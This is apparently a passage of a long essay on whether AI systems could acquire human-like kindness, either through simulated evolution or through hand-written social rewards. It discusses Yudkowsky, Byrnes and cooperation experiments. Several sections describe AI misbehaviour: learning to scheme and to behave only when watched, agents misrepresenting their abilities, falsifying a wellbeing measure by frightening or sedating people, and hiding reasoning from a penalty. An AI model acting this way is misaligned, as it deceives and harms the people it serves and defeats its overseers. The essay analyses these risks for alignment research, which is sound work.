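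How well people came to detect lies plausibly matters. A purely calculating person would never lie if every lie were detected, so guilt would add nothing. If no lies were detected, honest people would lose out to liars. Real honesty is most advantageous between these extremes, where lies are tempting but often fail.

### What a rerun would cost

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They gave each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, then multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year therefore takes

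10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

The full range of estimates is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the models of neurons are. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the year-long run would take between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate while forecasting when AI might transform the world. Ahuja and Schmidt explain her arithmetic in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and the average animal computed about as much as a nematode worm, at 10⁴ operations per second. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ operations. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, Cotra gave this estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

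Both estimates far exceed anything developers have done. Our World in Data reports that the largest training run with a known estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The last column below shows how long that growth would have to continue to reach each estimate.

| Estimate | Total operations | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra | Years of growth needed |
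|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low | 3 × 10³⁸ | 300 billion | 18 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion | 22 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 39 |

These times are probably too short, because the growth has depended on rapidly rising spending, which can't continue for decades. About half of notable models have no estimate, so a larger run may already exist, but one ten times as large would bring the dates forward by less than two years.

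The estimates also leave out the computation needed to simulate the creatures' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of this. One is around 10²⁹ operations for a simple environment, which would hardly change the total. Another is 10⁶⁰ for a molecule-by-molecule simulation of the whole Earth.

### Why intelligence would be cheaper to evolve than kindness

Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could evolve intelligence much more efficiently than nature did, perhaps by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could replace the savannah environment with a series of reasoning tests that gradually get harder.

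Most of these ways to reduce computation don't work for kindness. A computer can check the answers to a reasoning test, but a test of kindness measures only behaviour, so a calculating agent can pass it too. Leaving out gossip, rivals and failed deceptions would reduce computation, but Yudkowsky thinks these shaped human morality.

In one respect, evolving kindness might take less computation. Insects and worms account for most of the computation in these estimates, but much of what is distinctive about human social life evolved recently. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under 10⁷, with under 10¹¹ neurons each. Simulating that many people for two million years, using the simplest neuron model, would take at most about 6 × 10³⁴ operations, or about 60 million times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra.

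However, such a run would have to start from a simulated ape, which nobody has. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a simulated ape would be enough. Biologists are still guessing why human friendship evolved, so a designer would probably leave out at least one cause that mattered.

The fact that kindness evolved once does not show that it would evolve again. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Similarly, any species that examines its own values will find that they evolved, however unlikely those values were.

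Rerunning evolution in simulation also raises a moral objection, which Yudkowsky assumed Alexander shared. Selection works through early deaths and failures to reproduce, and in many pre-industrial societies about half of all children died before adulthood. If the simulated creatures could feel pain and grieve for their companions, a faithful rerun would cause suffering on an enormous scale. Using simpler creatures would weaken the objection, but it would also leave less reason to expect anything like human compassion from them.

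### Whether a small genome favours real friendliness

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if a developer could copy our ancestors' world perfectly, creatures trained in it by gradient descent would not be human-like.

Their reason is again that the genome was too small to hold a full guide to lying, whereas a large network can hold one. They add that our ancestors had to look like honest friends long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe, and that making them really care about their friends was a "simple hack" that selection could find.

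Population genetics supports part of this argument. Selection reliably favours a mutation only if its advantage is greater than about

1 ÷ (2*N*ₑ)

where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed. Below that threshold, chance largely decides whether the mutation spreads. For our ancestors *N*ₑ was around 10,000, so the threshold was about 0.005%.

Suppose a complete guide to deception consists of 1,000 rules, each of which raises a person's expected number of offspring by 0.001%. Together the rules raise it by about 1%, but each is too weak for selection to favour on its own. A single mutation that makes people warmer towards their friends, and also raises expected offspring by 1%, is far above the threshold for selection. Gradient descent can use much smaller improvements because it doesn't rely on differences in survival.

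But the genome doesn't have to contain the guide. Children learn from experience when they can get away with a lie, and "pursue your own advantage" might take even less genetic information than "care about your friends". So a small genome isn't enough to explain kindness. The argument also depends on the claim that social drives evolved before our ancestors were smart enough to calculate their own advantage. It is stronger if pretence is hard to keep up. In 1988, the economist Robert Frank argued that feelings such as guilt can benefit the people who have them, because the feelings are hard to fake and so lead others to trust those people.

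Gradient descent also favours some simple solutions, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised all the labels. Networks of the same design, trained with the correct labels, learned rules that also worked on new pictures, even though they could have memorised those labels too.

This weakens the contrast but doesn't show that gradient descent would produce kindness. "Say what the rater will approve of" may be as simple a rule for a network as "be honest". If so, a preference for simplicity wouldn't favor either.

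Developers could also add a bottleneck to gradient descent, as Shuvaev and colleagues did by having a small network, the "genome", generate the connections of a much larger one. To test the claim about friendliness, researchers could train networks with genomes of different sizes on tasks that reward looking honest, then see whether those with smaller genomes lie less when lying is safe.

### How easily kindness could have failed to evolve

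If a small genome were enough to produce kindness, most animals would be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares mention male lions, which routinely kill other males' cubs to have more of their own. Lionesses in the same pride often nurse one another's cubs, so lions are capable of care, but only narrowly. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry roost-mates, including some they aren't related to. Caring about some individuals has evolved many times, but caring about strangers in general seems much rarer.

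Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people became unusually kind because of the order in which their abilities evolved. Friendship, romantic love and family love came before our ancestors could reason explicitly about alliances, and these feelings blurred into general goodwill. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved a precise sense that one individual shares 50% of their genes and another 12.5%. They could then form alliances by explicit agreement, without any goodwill towards outsiders.

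Culture adds further accidents. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Christianity played an essential part in ending most slavery, because it taught that God had made everyone and that all souls were equal, and its followers felt obliged to spread this belief to distant peoples. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about anyone outside their own kind.

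That number is only an illustration, and the history may be less fragile than they suggest. Mozi taught impartial care in ancient China, which shows that people could reach a similar idea without Christianity. But Mozi and the Christians had the same inherited drives, so his example shows only that human culture can reach universal concern in more than one way, and we can infer little from it about creatures with different drives.

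### Evolving a reward for other people's apples

Researchers have evolved simple social rewards on a small scale. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) studied 50 agents that played two computer games in groups of five. In Cleanup, agents earned a point for each apple they picked, but apples stopped growing unless some agents left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earned nothing. In Harvest, apples grew back only if the agents left enough unpicked. Agents could also give up one point to take 50 from another agent.

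Each agent learned how to play by reinforcement learning. On top of its own points, it received an internal reward from a tiny network:

*u* = *v*₁ × max(0, **w**₁·**f** + *b*₁) + *v*₂ × max(0, **w**₂·**f** + *b*₂)

Here **f** is a list of five numbers, one for each player, that track the points earned recently. An apple's effect on it halved after about 27 steps. The network had only 14 adjustable numbers, and their values determined whether an agent might enjoy other agents' success, resent it or ignore it. These numbers stayed fixed while an agent learned to play, and evolution changed them slowly across the population. Fitness depended only on apples and fines, so an internal reward could spread only through the behaviour it produced.

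The results depended on who played with whom, and on whose score decided which networks survived.

| Grouping | Internal reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Almost nothing in Cleanup, about 400 points in Harvest |
| Random | Each agent's own, selected by that agent's score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | No better |
| Cooperators with cooperators | Each agent's own, selected by that agent's score | Very high scores |
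| Random | One shared by all five, selected by the group's total score | Equally high scores |

Suppose, for example, that each cleaner gives up 2 apples and makes 5 more grow, which all five players share equally. If all five clean, each ends up with 3 apples, for a group total of 15. If one stops cleaning, that agent gets 4 apples and the others get 2 each, for a total of 12. Selection by individual scores therefore favours the freeloader, while selection by group totals favours the group in which everyone cleans. Grouping similar agents together also favours cleaning, because freeloaders then mostly meet other freeloaders.

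In Cleanup, the shared network evolved to be fairly simple. Wang and colleagues think it was enough for agents to find it rewarding when others earned points, which is close to Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. The Harvest network had two parts with opposite effects, perhaps because agents also needed to react when others took too many apples.

This is good evidence that selection can produce a social reward that nobody wrote by hand, if the population has the right structure. But the researchers chose that structure by deciding that groups would share a reward network and that the group's total would determine its survival. In nature, by contrast, genes for caring have to compete with genes for freeloading.

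Wang and colleagues also let every agent know the others' exact points. A brain has to work out how others feel from faces, voices and words, which is the difficulty behind the symbol grounding problem. Since no agent could disguise its points, the deceivers and detectors that Yudkowsky considers essential never appeared.

### Selection among language models

More recent experiments apply selection to language models, which can reason, negotiate and lie. These experiments evolve a strategy or a set of written instructions, not an internal reward.

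In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Twelve simulated players then used these strategies. At each step, one player replaced another with a copy of itself, and more successful players were more likely to do this. The process ended when all twelve players had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated it 500 times for each condition.

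When the three attitudes started with equal numbers, the aggressive players took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and how the request was worded. Chance alone would give 33%, so selection worked against aggression. In another setup, eight of the twelve players started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident. Aggressive players then took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with 67% by chance, so selection had little effect on them. An accidental defection can start a long series of defections between strategies that retaliate. This supports Yudkowsky's point that imperfect information changes what evolves.

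Larger populations may also behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that when Willis and colleagues simulated hundreds of agents copying successful strategies, newer models made the outcome worse for the whole group.

Evolved cooperation is weak evidence of evolved kindness, because self-interest can also produce it. *CoopEval* (2026) tested several rules that reward cooperation, including one that let agents make contracts, and reports that with such rules in place, evolutionary pressure raised cooperation to between 90% and 100%. The models' stated reasons almost never included a dislike of inequality or a wish to follow social norms. They may have had such motives without stating them, but the result can be explained without them. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) shows mathematically that purely self-interested learners can come to cooperate if they care enough about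 future rewards.

In the experiment closest to our ancestors' world, *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) placed language-model agents with different moral outlooks in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. Over 20 runs in four settings, agents that cared about everyone, or about those that returned favours, had the most stable success, while selfish agents did badly. But these agents had already learned from human text how generous and selfish people behave, and how others respond to them. The simulation therefore partly tests what people have written about morality, and can't show what would evolve without that influence.

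Selection can also change traits that nobody meant to select. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran markets of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. All used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it charged for each token and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. In runs without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, so the random changes to the instructions don't explain the fall.

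No agent knew how the market paid, so none could have planned to cut corners. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe work by Ying and colleagues, in which agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. Those agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. A developer who selected agents for winning their partners' trust could end up with agents that are good at seeming trustworthy.

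### Kindness towards whom

Even if a simulation produced real concern for others, the concern might not extend to people. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave 64 learning agents different artificial genomes of six genes each. They wrote the social reward instead of evolving it. Each agent received its own payoff plus a fraction of its partner's, equal to the share of genes they had in common.

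The agents learned to help a partner only when the share of genes they had in common was greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. If helping cost 1 and gave the partner 2, an agent would help partners that shared four of its six genes but not those that shared two. A human user would share none, so an agent would not help them, however small the cost.

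Byrnes has raised the same worry about evolution in simulation more generally. He expects that even a successful run would give AIs social drives towards the other AIs in the simulation, but not necessarily towards humans. One reader found this strange, because an AI would need some way to tell simulated people from real ones. The reader argued that an AI that grew up among realistic simulated humans should recognise real humans as the same kind of being, just as people readily see minds in animals.

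Recognising a mind is different from caring about it. As Byrnes pointed out, people respond to some animals with the full range of their social drives and keep others in factory farms. He thinks nobody could predict whether evolved AIs would treat humans as friends, as outsiders or as things to which their social drives don't apply.

The balance of power between an AI and people would also differ from that in the simulation. In Trivers's theory, helping benefits the helper when the other party is likely to return the favour. Simulated partners of equal strength can return favours, but people may have little to offer a much more capable AI. A drive to help that depended on getting something back would then fade or shift to other partners, while one that responded to suffering itself might survive.

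Researchers could test this on a small scale by evolving agents like those of Wang and colleagues, then adding a new kind of player that looks different, earns points in a different way and can never repay anyone or do any cleaning. In the original design, the reward network had one input for each of the five players, so a newcomer would have no input until the researchers decided whether its points should count.

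## Writing social drives into an AI's reward function

Developers could also skip evolution and write concern for people into the reward function by hand. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed this in 2001. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use what those machines had learned to reward a more intelligent machine when people were happy and penalise it when they were unhappy. Hibbard called the result "unconditional love for all humans".

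Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people, which tiny smiley faces would never fool.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that no set of examples can determine where a concept ends. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Each labelled photograph halves the number of remaining ways, so even a billion photographs make almost no difference. Whether the recogniser classifies a smile a few molecules wide as a smile therefore depends on its inductive bias. People find the answer obvious only because they know what they want the smiles for.

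Hibbard was right about ordinary pictures, which recognisers now sort very well. But an AI that gets its reward from a recogniser will search for whatever makes the recogniser respond most. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran such a search on a good image recogniser. It produced pictures that look like static to people but were classified by the network as robins or cheetahs with more than 99% confidence. High accuracy on photographs is therefore weak evidence about how well a recogniser will work when a system is searching for inputs that trigger it.

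Yudkowsky's other objection applies even to a perfect recogniser. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In 2004 Hibbard changed the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the AI would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers agreeing with it.

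### Mothers, babies and guardrails

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". He expected advanced AI to try to stay in existence and gain control, and the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to give AI such instincts technically, and he repeated the proposal in 2026.

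Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called this a simplified version of his own idea. He wants AI systems to have built-in objectives that limit what they can do, much as innate drives do in animals. His examples include submission to humans, empathy, and simpler objectives such as not running people over. In a design he published in 2022, a fixed module scores how bad each predicted situation would be, and the system plans its actions to keep that score low.

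Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Las Vegas conference that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly and that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Her objection is reasonable, because a mother responds when her baby cries but decides what it eats and when it sleeps, and few adults want an AI to treat them like that.

Parental drives can also fix on the wrong target. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks much larger than themselves, partly because one cuckoo chick's rapid calls sound like a whole brood of warblers. As with Yudkowsky's smiley faces, the drive works normally, but the wrong thing triggers it.

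Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun's design could lead to kind AI, but only if someone first worked out what to put in the fixed module, a hard problem that LeCun had left open. Empathy is the result the designers want, but they would still have to write code that produces it. Hinton's proposal has the same gap.

### Why a reward for good conduct is not a social drive

An obvious way to fill the gap is to reward an AI for behaving well. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes imagines an engineer who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want someone to notice it following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them, because the reward depends on being noticed.

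Harsher penalties don't solve this. Suppose breaking a rule gains the robot 1 point, and the engineer catches 2% of violations. On average, breaking the rule is worth

1 − 0.02 × penalty

so a penalty of 60 makes it worth −0.2, and the robot should stop. But if the robot can identify some occasions when nobody is watching, it still gains a full point on each of them. The larger the penalty, the more the robot benefits from being able to tell these occasions apart.

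In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes applies the same reasoning to traps, in which developers give an AI a fake chance to misbehave and punish it for taking it. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the gate open, the prisoner will still escape, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail without reducing his desire to be free.

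Byrnes argues that a learner won't necessarily prefer "follow the rules" to "follow the rules unless nobody can tell" just because it is simpler, since game-playing programs easily learn exceptions like this. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. A preference for simplicity can decide between two rules that fit the AI's experience equally well, but here the AI has direct experience of breaking rules and getting away with it.

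Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. A video game score is behaviorist, and so is a rating from a model trained to imitate human judges. He thinks that nearly all the reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist, and that all of them would eventually lead a capable AI to scheme.

That conclusion is too strong for current language models. When Anthropic's researchers told a model that cheating was acceptable, it cheated as much as before but misbehaved far less elsewhere. What a model learns from a reward therefore also depends on what it has learned from text. Byrnes is mainly concerned with agents that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning, which would have nothing like Approval Reward unless a programmer added it.

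The alternative is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines a button that would get his spouse a bubble tea but kill billions of peaceful aliens, too far away for anyone on Earth ever to find out. He wouldn't press it, even though no one could punish him, because thinking about the aliens' deaths would itself be unpleasant, as immediately as stubbing a toe. An AI with a behaviorist reward isn't penalized for such a thought, because its reward depends only on measured behaviour and outcomes.

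If nothing bad ever happens to Byrnes when distant strangers such as the aliens suffer, we might expect his brain to learn that their suffering doesn't matter. He suggests that the brain avoids this lesson because its learned detector of other people updates only when a person is physically present. At other times, the detector still responds to thoughts about people but stops learning.

Rewards based on an agent's thoughts can still be unsafe. Curiosity is such a reward, since it depends on what the agent finds surprising, and Byrnes thinks it makes AI harder to align. An agent could also learn to think in ways that the reward function fails to detect, much as people avoid thinking about a beggar they have just passed. A penalty on unkind thoughts could backfire, like Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, by making those thoughts harder to find without eliminating them.

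### What to copy and what to leave out

Byrnes thinks too few people work on problems like these. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says most researchers forgot about agents built on reinforcement learning once language models arrived. Like LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver, he expects the field to return to them. A companion piece, *Reward Function Design*, asks what general principle keeps human social drives from producing ruthless people, and whether it would also work in a machine.

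Byrnes's most detailed attempt at an answer is *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). It assumes that someone has discovered how the human cortex produces intelligence and has built an AI that works the same way. In this scenario, the programmers know the AI is ruthless and ask him what reward function to write.

He would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out their counterparts for enemies, Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. An AI that enjoyed its enemies' suffering or liked picking fights would be dangerous, and he sees no need for either trait. He would also leave out teenage angst and the desire for status.

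Sympathy Reward is not enough by itself, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good could strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Approval Reward should counteract this, because it leads people to feel pride, respect what others want, and follow norms as ends in themselves. He finds its effects harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and their combined effects harder still.

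Much depends on what the AI would take pride in. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. His friends and favourite celebrities might admire wine, so knowing about it wins their approval. Or Bob might simply love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then feel proud of being like them.

Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI. If an AI wants a person's approval, every success will involve that person expressing approval, but only some will involve the AI being honest. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because the person reacts at once to how the AI comes across. Byrnes therefore prefers the second route. He would make the AI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, in the hope that it would come to take pride in finding the truth and telling people about it.

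Byrnes's evidence that curiosity leads to honesty is mostly himself, since he explains his own strictness about honesty this way. He acknowledges that he may be drawn to the idea because it is familiar. Plenty of people who love understanding things have also lied to protect their theories or careers, so the link is far from certain. Byrnes would ask this truth-seeking AI to study how the world could survive more dangerous AIs and to discuss the options with people. He says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the other plans are worse.

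### Moving the drives into a machine

In Byrnes's account of the brain, crude detectors of faces and voices work with predictors that have learned from a person's own feelings. An AI has neither, so its designers would have to supply three things.

| What the AI needs | How Byrnes would supply it | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of human emotions that the reward function can read | Let the AI watch many videos of people, then find and label the concepts it has formed | Nobody has a full working model of human emotions, and the labels may stop fitting |
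| A habit of using those concepts when it meets or thinks about people | Detect faces and voices with ordinary software, and reward the AI for paying attention to people | The detectors decide who counts as a person |
| Something that turns those thoughts into Sympathy and Approval Reward | Videos for sympathy, and conversations with people who react to the AI for approval | Approval from real people also rewards flattery |

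Byrnes considered two other ways to supply the emotional concepts. The AI could have human-like emotions of its own and learn to recognise them in others, as he thinks people do, or programmers could write the concepts by hand. He thinks writing them by hand hardly makes sense, because most of the work is connecting a concept like grief to everything that can cause or express it, and the AI has to learn those connections from experience.

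Finding concepts inside a trained network has become more realistic, as the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. But nobody rewarded that model for activating them. If a model's reward depended on a pattern representing "this person is happy", training could strengthen the pattern in situations where nobody is happy.

Designers could also choose whose approval the AI cares about, using software that recognises particular people in a video. Parents don't have this control over their teenagers, who may idolise bad role models.

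Byrnes worries most about when an AI should stop learning from human labels, such as those saying which of its actions are honest. If it keeps learning, it will eventually do things that people can't judge properly, and it will learn whatever they mistakenly call honest. If it stops, its idea of honesty will stay the same while its understanding of the world changes, until the old idea no longer fits. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has no solution. Hibbard's two versions each have one of these weaknesses. His 2001 machine had a fixed recogniser that could give wrong results in new situations, and his 2004 machine kept learning from agreement that it could manufacture.

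### Who counts, who has power and what wins

Byrnes describes three ways a powerful AI could turn out badly even if its designers solved all of these problems and its social drives worked.

An AI with social drives might care about the wrong things. Most people feel nothing for bacteria, and an AI might come to feel nothing for humans. It might also care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources that people needed. In humans, the innate detectors settle the clear cases, and culture and self-interest influence the rest. For example, someone may begin to care about bees after reading about them, or decide that another person doesn't matter because that person's suffering is unpleasant to them. Byrnes would tune an AI's detectors to people only and rely on people's concern for animals to protect animals. That is a bleak prospect for animals, given how people treat them in factory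 farms.

Norms might also depend on a balance of power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. An AI far more capable than everyone around it might find the idea of being caught absurd, and then nothing would stop it from lying. But he points out that people care how they would look to Jesus or even to a cartoon character, neither of whom is likely to expose them in public. He also dreads being caught in a lie that nobody would mind, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. So he thinks his real motive is pride in being honest.

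Byrnes also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for three decades. Lee is a poor example, because his government detained opponents without trial, one of them for more than 20 years. Byrnes concludes that some motives survive extreme differences in power, but only when the AI's drives are set up correctly. He therefore wants honesty to come from a love of understanding rather than a wish to please.

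Finally, the desire for good outcomes might overwhelm everything else. An AI that wanted maximum pleasure but also respected social norms might slowly shift the norms until they allowed the heroin drips. Byrnes replies that an AI with foresight would notice this and that its pride could make it object. He adds that there should be a range where Sympathy Reward is strong enough to help but not so strong that it takes over.

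There may be no such range for an AI that keeps getting more powerful. Suppose drugging someone against their will gives the AI a shame penalty of 50 points and gives the person 100 units of pleasure, which Sympathy Reward multiplies by a strength *s*. The AI refuses as long as 100*s* is less than 50, so *s* must be below 0.5. If a new technology can produce 10,000 units, *s* must be below 0.005. Relieving an ordinary pain worth 10 units would then give the AI less than 0.05 points, so it would hardly bother. There is still a suitable range only if the AI's shame grows along with what it can do, and Byrnes doesn't explain how to ensure that.

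### Agents that dislike inequality

Researchers have already written simple social rewards for artificial agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed theirs from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

utility = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which one is ahead of others)

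The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Hughes and colleagues gave this reward to groups of five agents in two games, Cleanup and Harvest. Wang and colleagues later evolved a social reward in the same games.

Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games. When all five agents had a guilt term in their reward, two of them regularly cleaned the polluted water in Cleanup and the group collected many apples. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, where agents have to hold back from picking. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single agent with an envy term could protect the apples by fining those that took too many, although the group lost a huge amount to fines.

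In both games, agents are tempted to take apples because the benefit is immediate and the damage comes later. Guilt and envy help by penalizing greed as soon as it happens. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup, it stopped helping. They also tested pairs of agents in a simple version of the dictator game, where agents with guilt gave apples away even though this could only reduce their own total. But groups needed a high proportion of agents with guilt to succeed, because selfish agents could exploit the others.

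To see how the guilt term works with two agents, suppose you can keep 10 apples and leave 2 for the other agent, or you can take 6 each, and β is 0.6. Keeping 10 is worth 10 − 0.6 × (10 − 2) = 5.2, while an equal split is worth 6, so you share. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with β at only 0.05, which would make keeping 10 worth 9.6, more than an equal split. That was enough in their games because they compare a running record of recent rewards at every step, so each apple counts many times. If the record halves about every 27 steps, as it did for Wang and colleagues, an apple counts about 40 times. Picking one while ahead of everyone then adds a guilt penalty of about 40 × 0.05 = 2, twice what the apple is worth.

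The formula needs a number for how well the other agent is doing. In these games the computer supplies the correct number, but for people an AI would have to rely on a measure such as ratings, smiles or what they say about themselves, and it might be able to interfere with that measure.

| What the AI does | Its own share | The other's real share | The other's measured share | Utility with β = 0.6 |
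|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Shares equally | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keeps 10 and falsifies the measure | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The AI does better by falsifying the measure than by sharing, as long as the act of falsifying subtracts less than 4 from its reward. Strengthening guilt by raising β wouldn't help, because the penalty is zero whenever the measured gap is zero. For a real AI, falsifying the measure could mean frightening people into giving high ratings, or sedating them so that they stop complaining. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting*, Byrnes makes the general point that if signs of happiness and distress are part of the reward, an AI can score more by forcing people to show happiness or by altering them so that they do.

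One advantage of guilt over Sympathy Reward is that it limits how much the AI can gain by falsifying the measure. At most, the AI can reduce the guilt penalty to zero, which gains 4.8 in this example. Sympathy Reward has no such limit, because it adds a share of the other's measured happiness. If the share is 0.6, making the measure read 1,000 adds 600 to the reward. Capping the reward would reduce the incentive to falsify the measure, but the AI would then have no reason to help anyone beyond the cap.

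### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used hand-written moral rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. To keep the model from repeating text about the game from its training data, they called the moves "action1" and "action2".

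They compared several rewards, including the model's own points, a 3-point penalty for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, and the sum of both players' points, which they called utilitarian. They trained each version for 1,000 episodes and ran it five times with different random starts.

Against an opponent that copied its last move, the model trained on its own points learned to defect. The model with the rule almost never defected against a cooperator, and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. This happened even though the model was instructed in every round to get the highest score it could. Models that first learned to be selfish also became more cooperative when Tennant and colleagues switched them to a moral reward halfway through training.

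The models then played four other games with new names for the moves. The model with the rule nearly always followed it. The utilitarian model cooperated in every game, including one where defecting would have given the two players more in total. In training, cooperating had always been the best move for the two players together, and the model apparently learned simply to cooperate. The model's behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", which suggests that its training was partly tied to what those labels had originally meant.

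*MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the experiment's test games were too close to the training game to show that the model had learned a general moral principle. Its own method rewards a model's moral reasoning as well as its choice, and the paper reports success with utilitarian and duty-based reasoning but not with virtue ethics. Rewarding the reasoning makes the model's decisions easier to follow, but the Google accident shows that a model can change what it writes in its reasoning without changing what it does.

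Moral rewards can also disadvantage the model that has them. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that ethical constraints tend to make models cooperate more but can let selfish opponents exploit them, as happened to the guilty agents in Cleanup.

This kind of result may not require a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) starts from a formula for an economic character called *homo moralis*, who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The researchers calculated the choices that follow from the formula in a version of the prisoner's dilemma and trained GPT-4o to copy them. They used the formula only to write training examples, so the social preference was in the data and not in the model's reward.

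All these rewards and examples are behaviorist in Byrnes's sense, because they depend on which move the model makes. The experiments show that developers can teach a language model a moral habit quite easily. None of the experiments let the model gain by defecting where the scoring couldn't detect it, so they don't show whether the habit would survive in that situation.

### Feeling a partner's hunger

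Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tried something closer to a drive. Their agents have very simple bodies with an energy level they need to keep up, and their reward is relief from low energy. The simplest experiment copies one in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent has food and at each step can eat it or pass it to a partner. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy drops to low with a 10% chance per step. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

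Low energy counts as 3.00 units of discomfort and high energy as 0.05. In the most important version, half of the partner's discomfort is added to the agent's own:

discomfort = own + 0.5 × partner's

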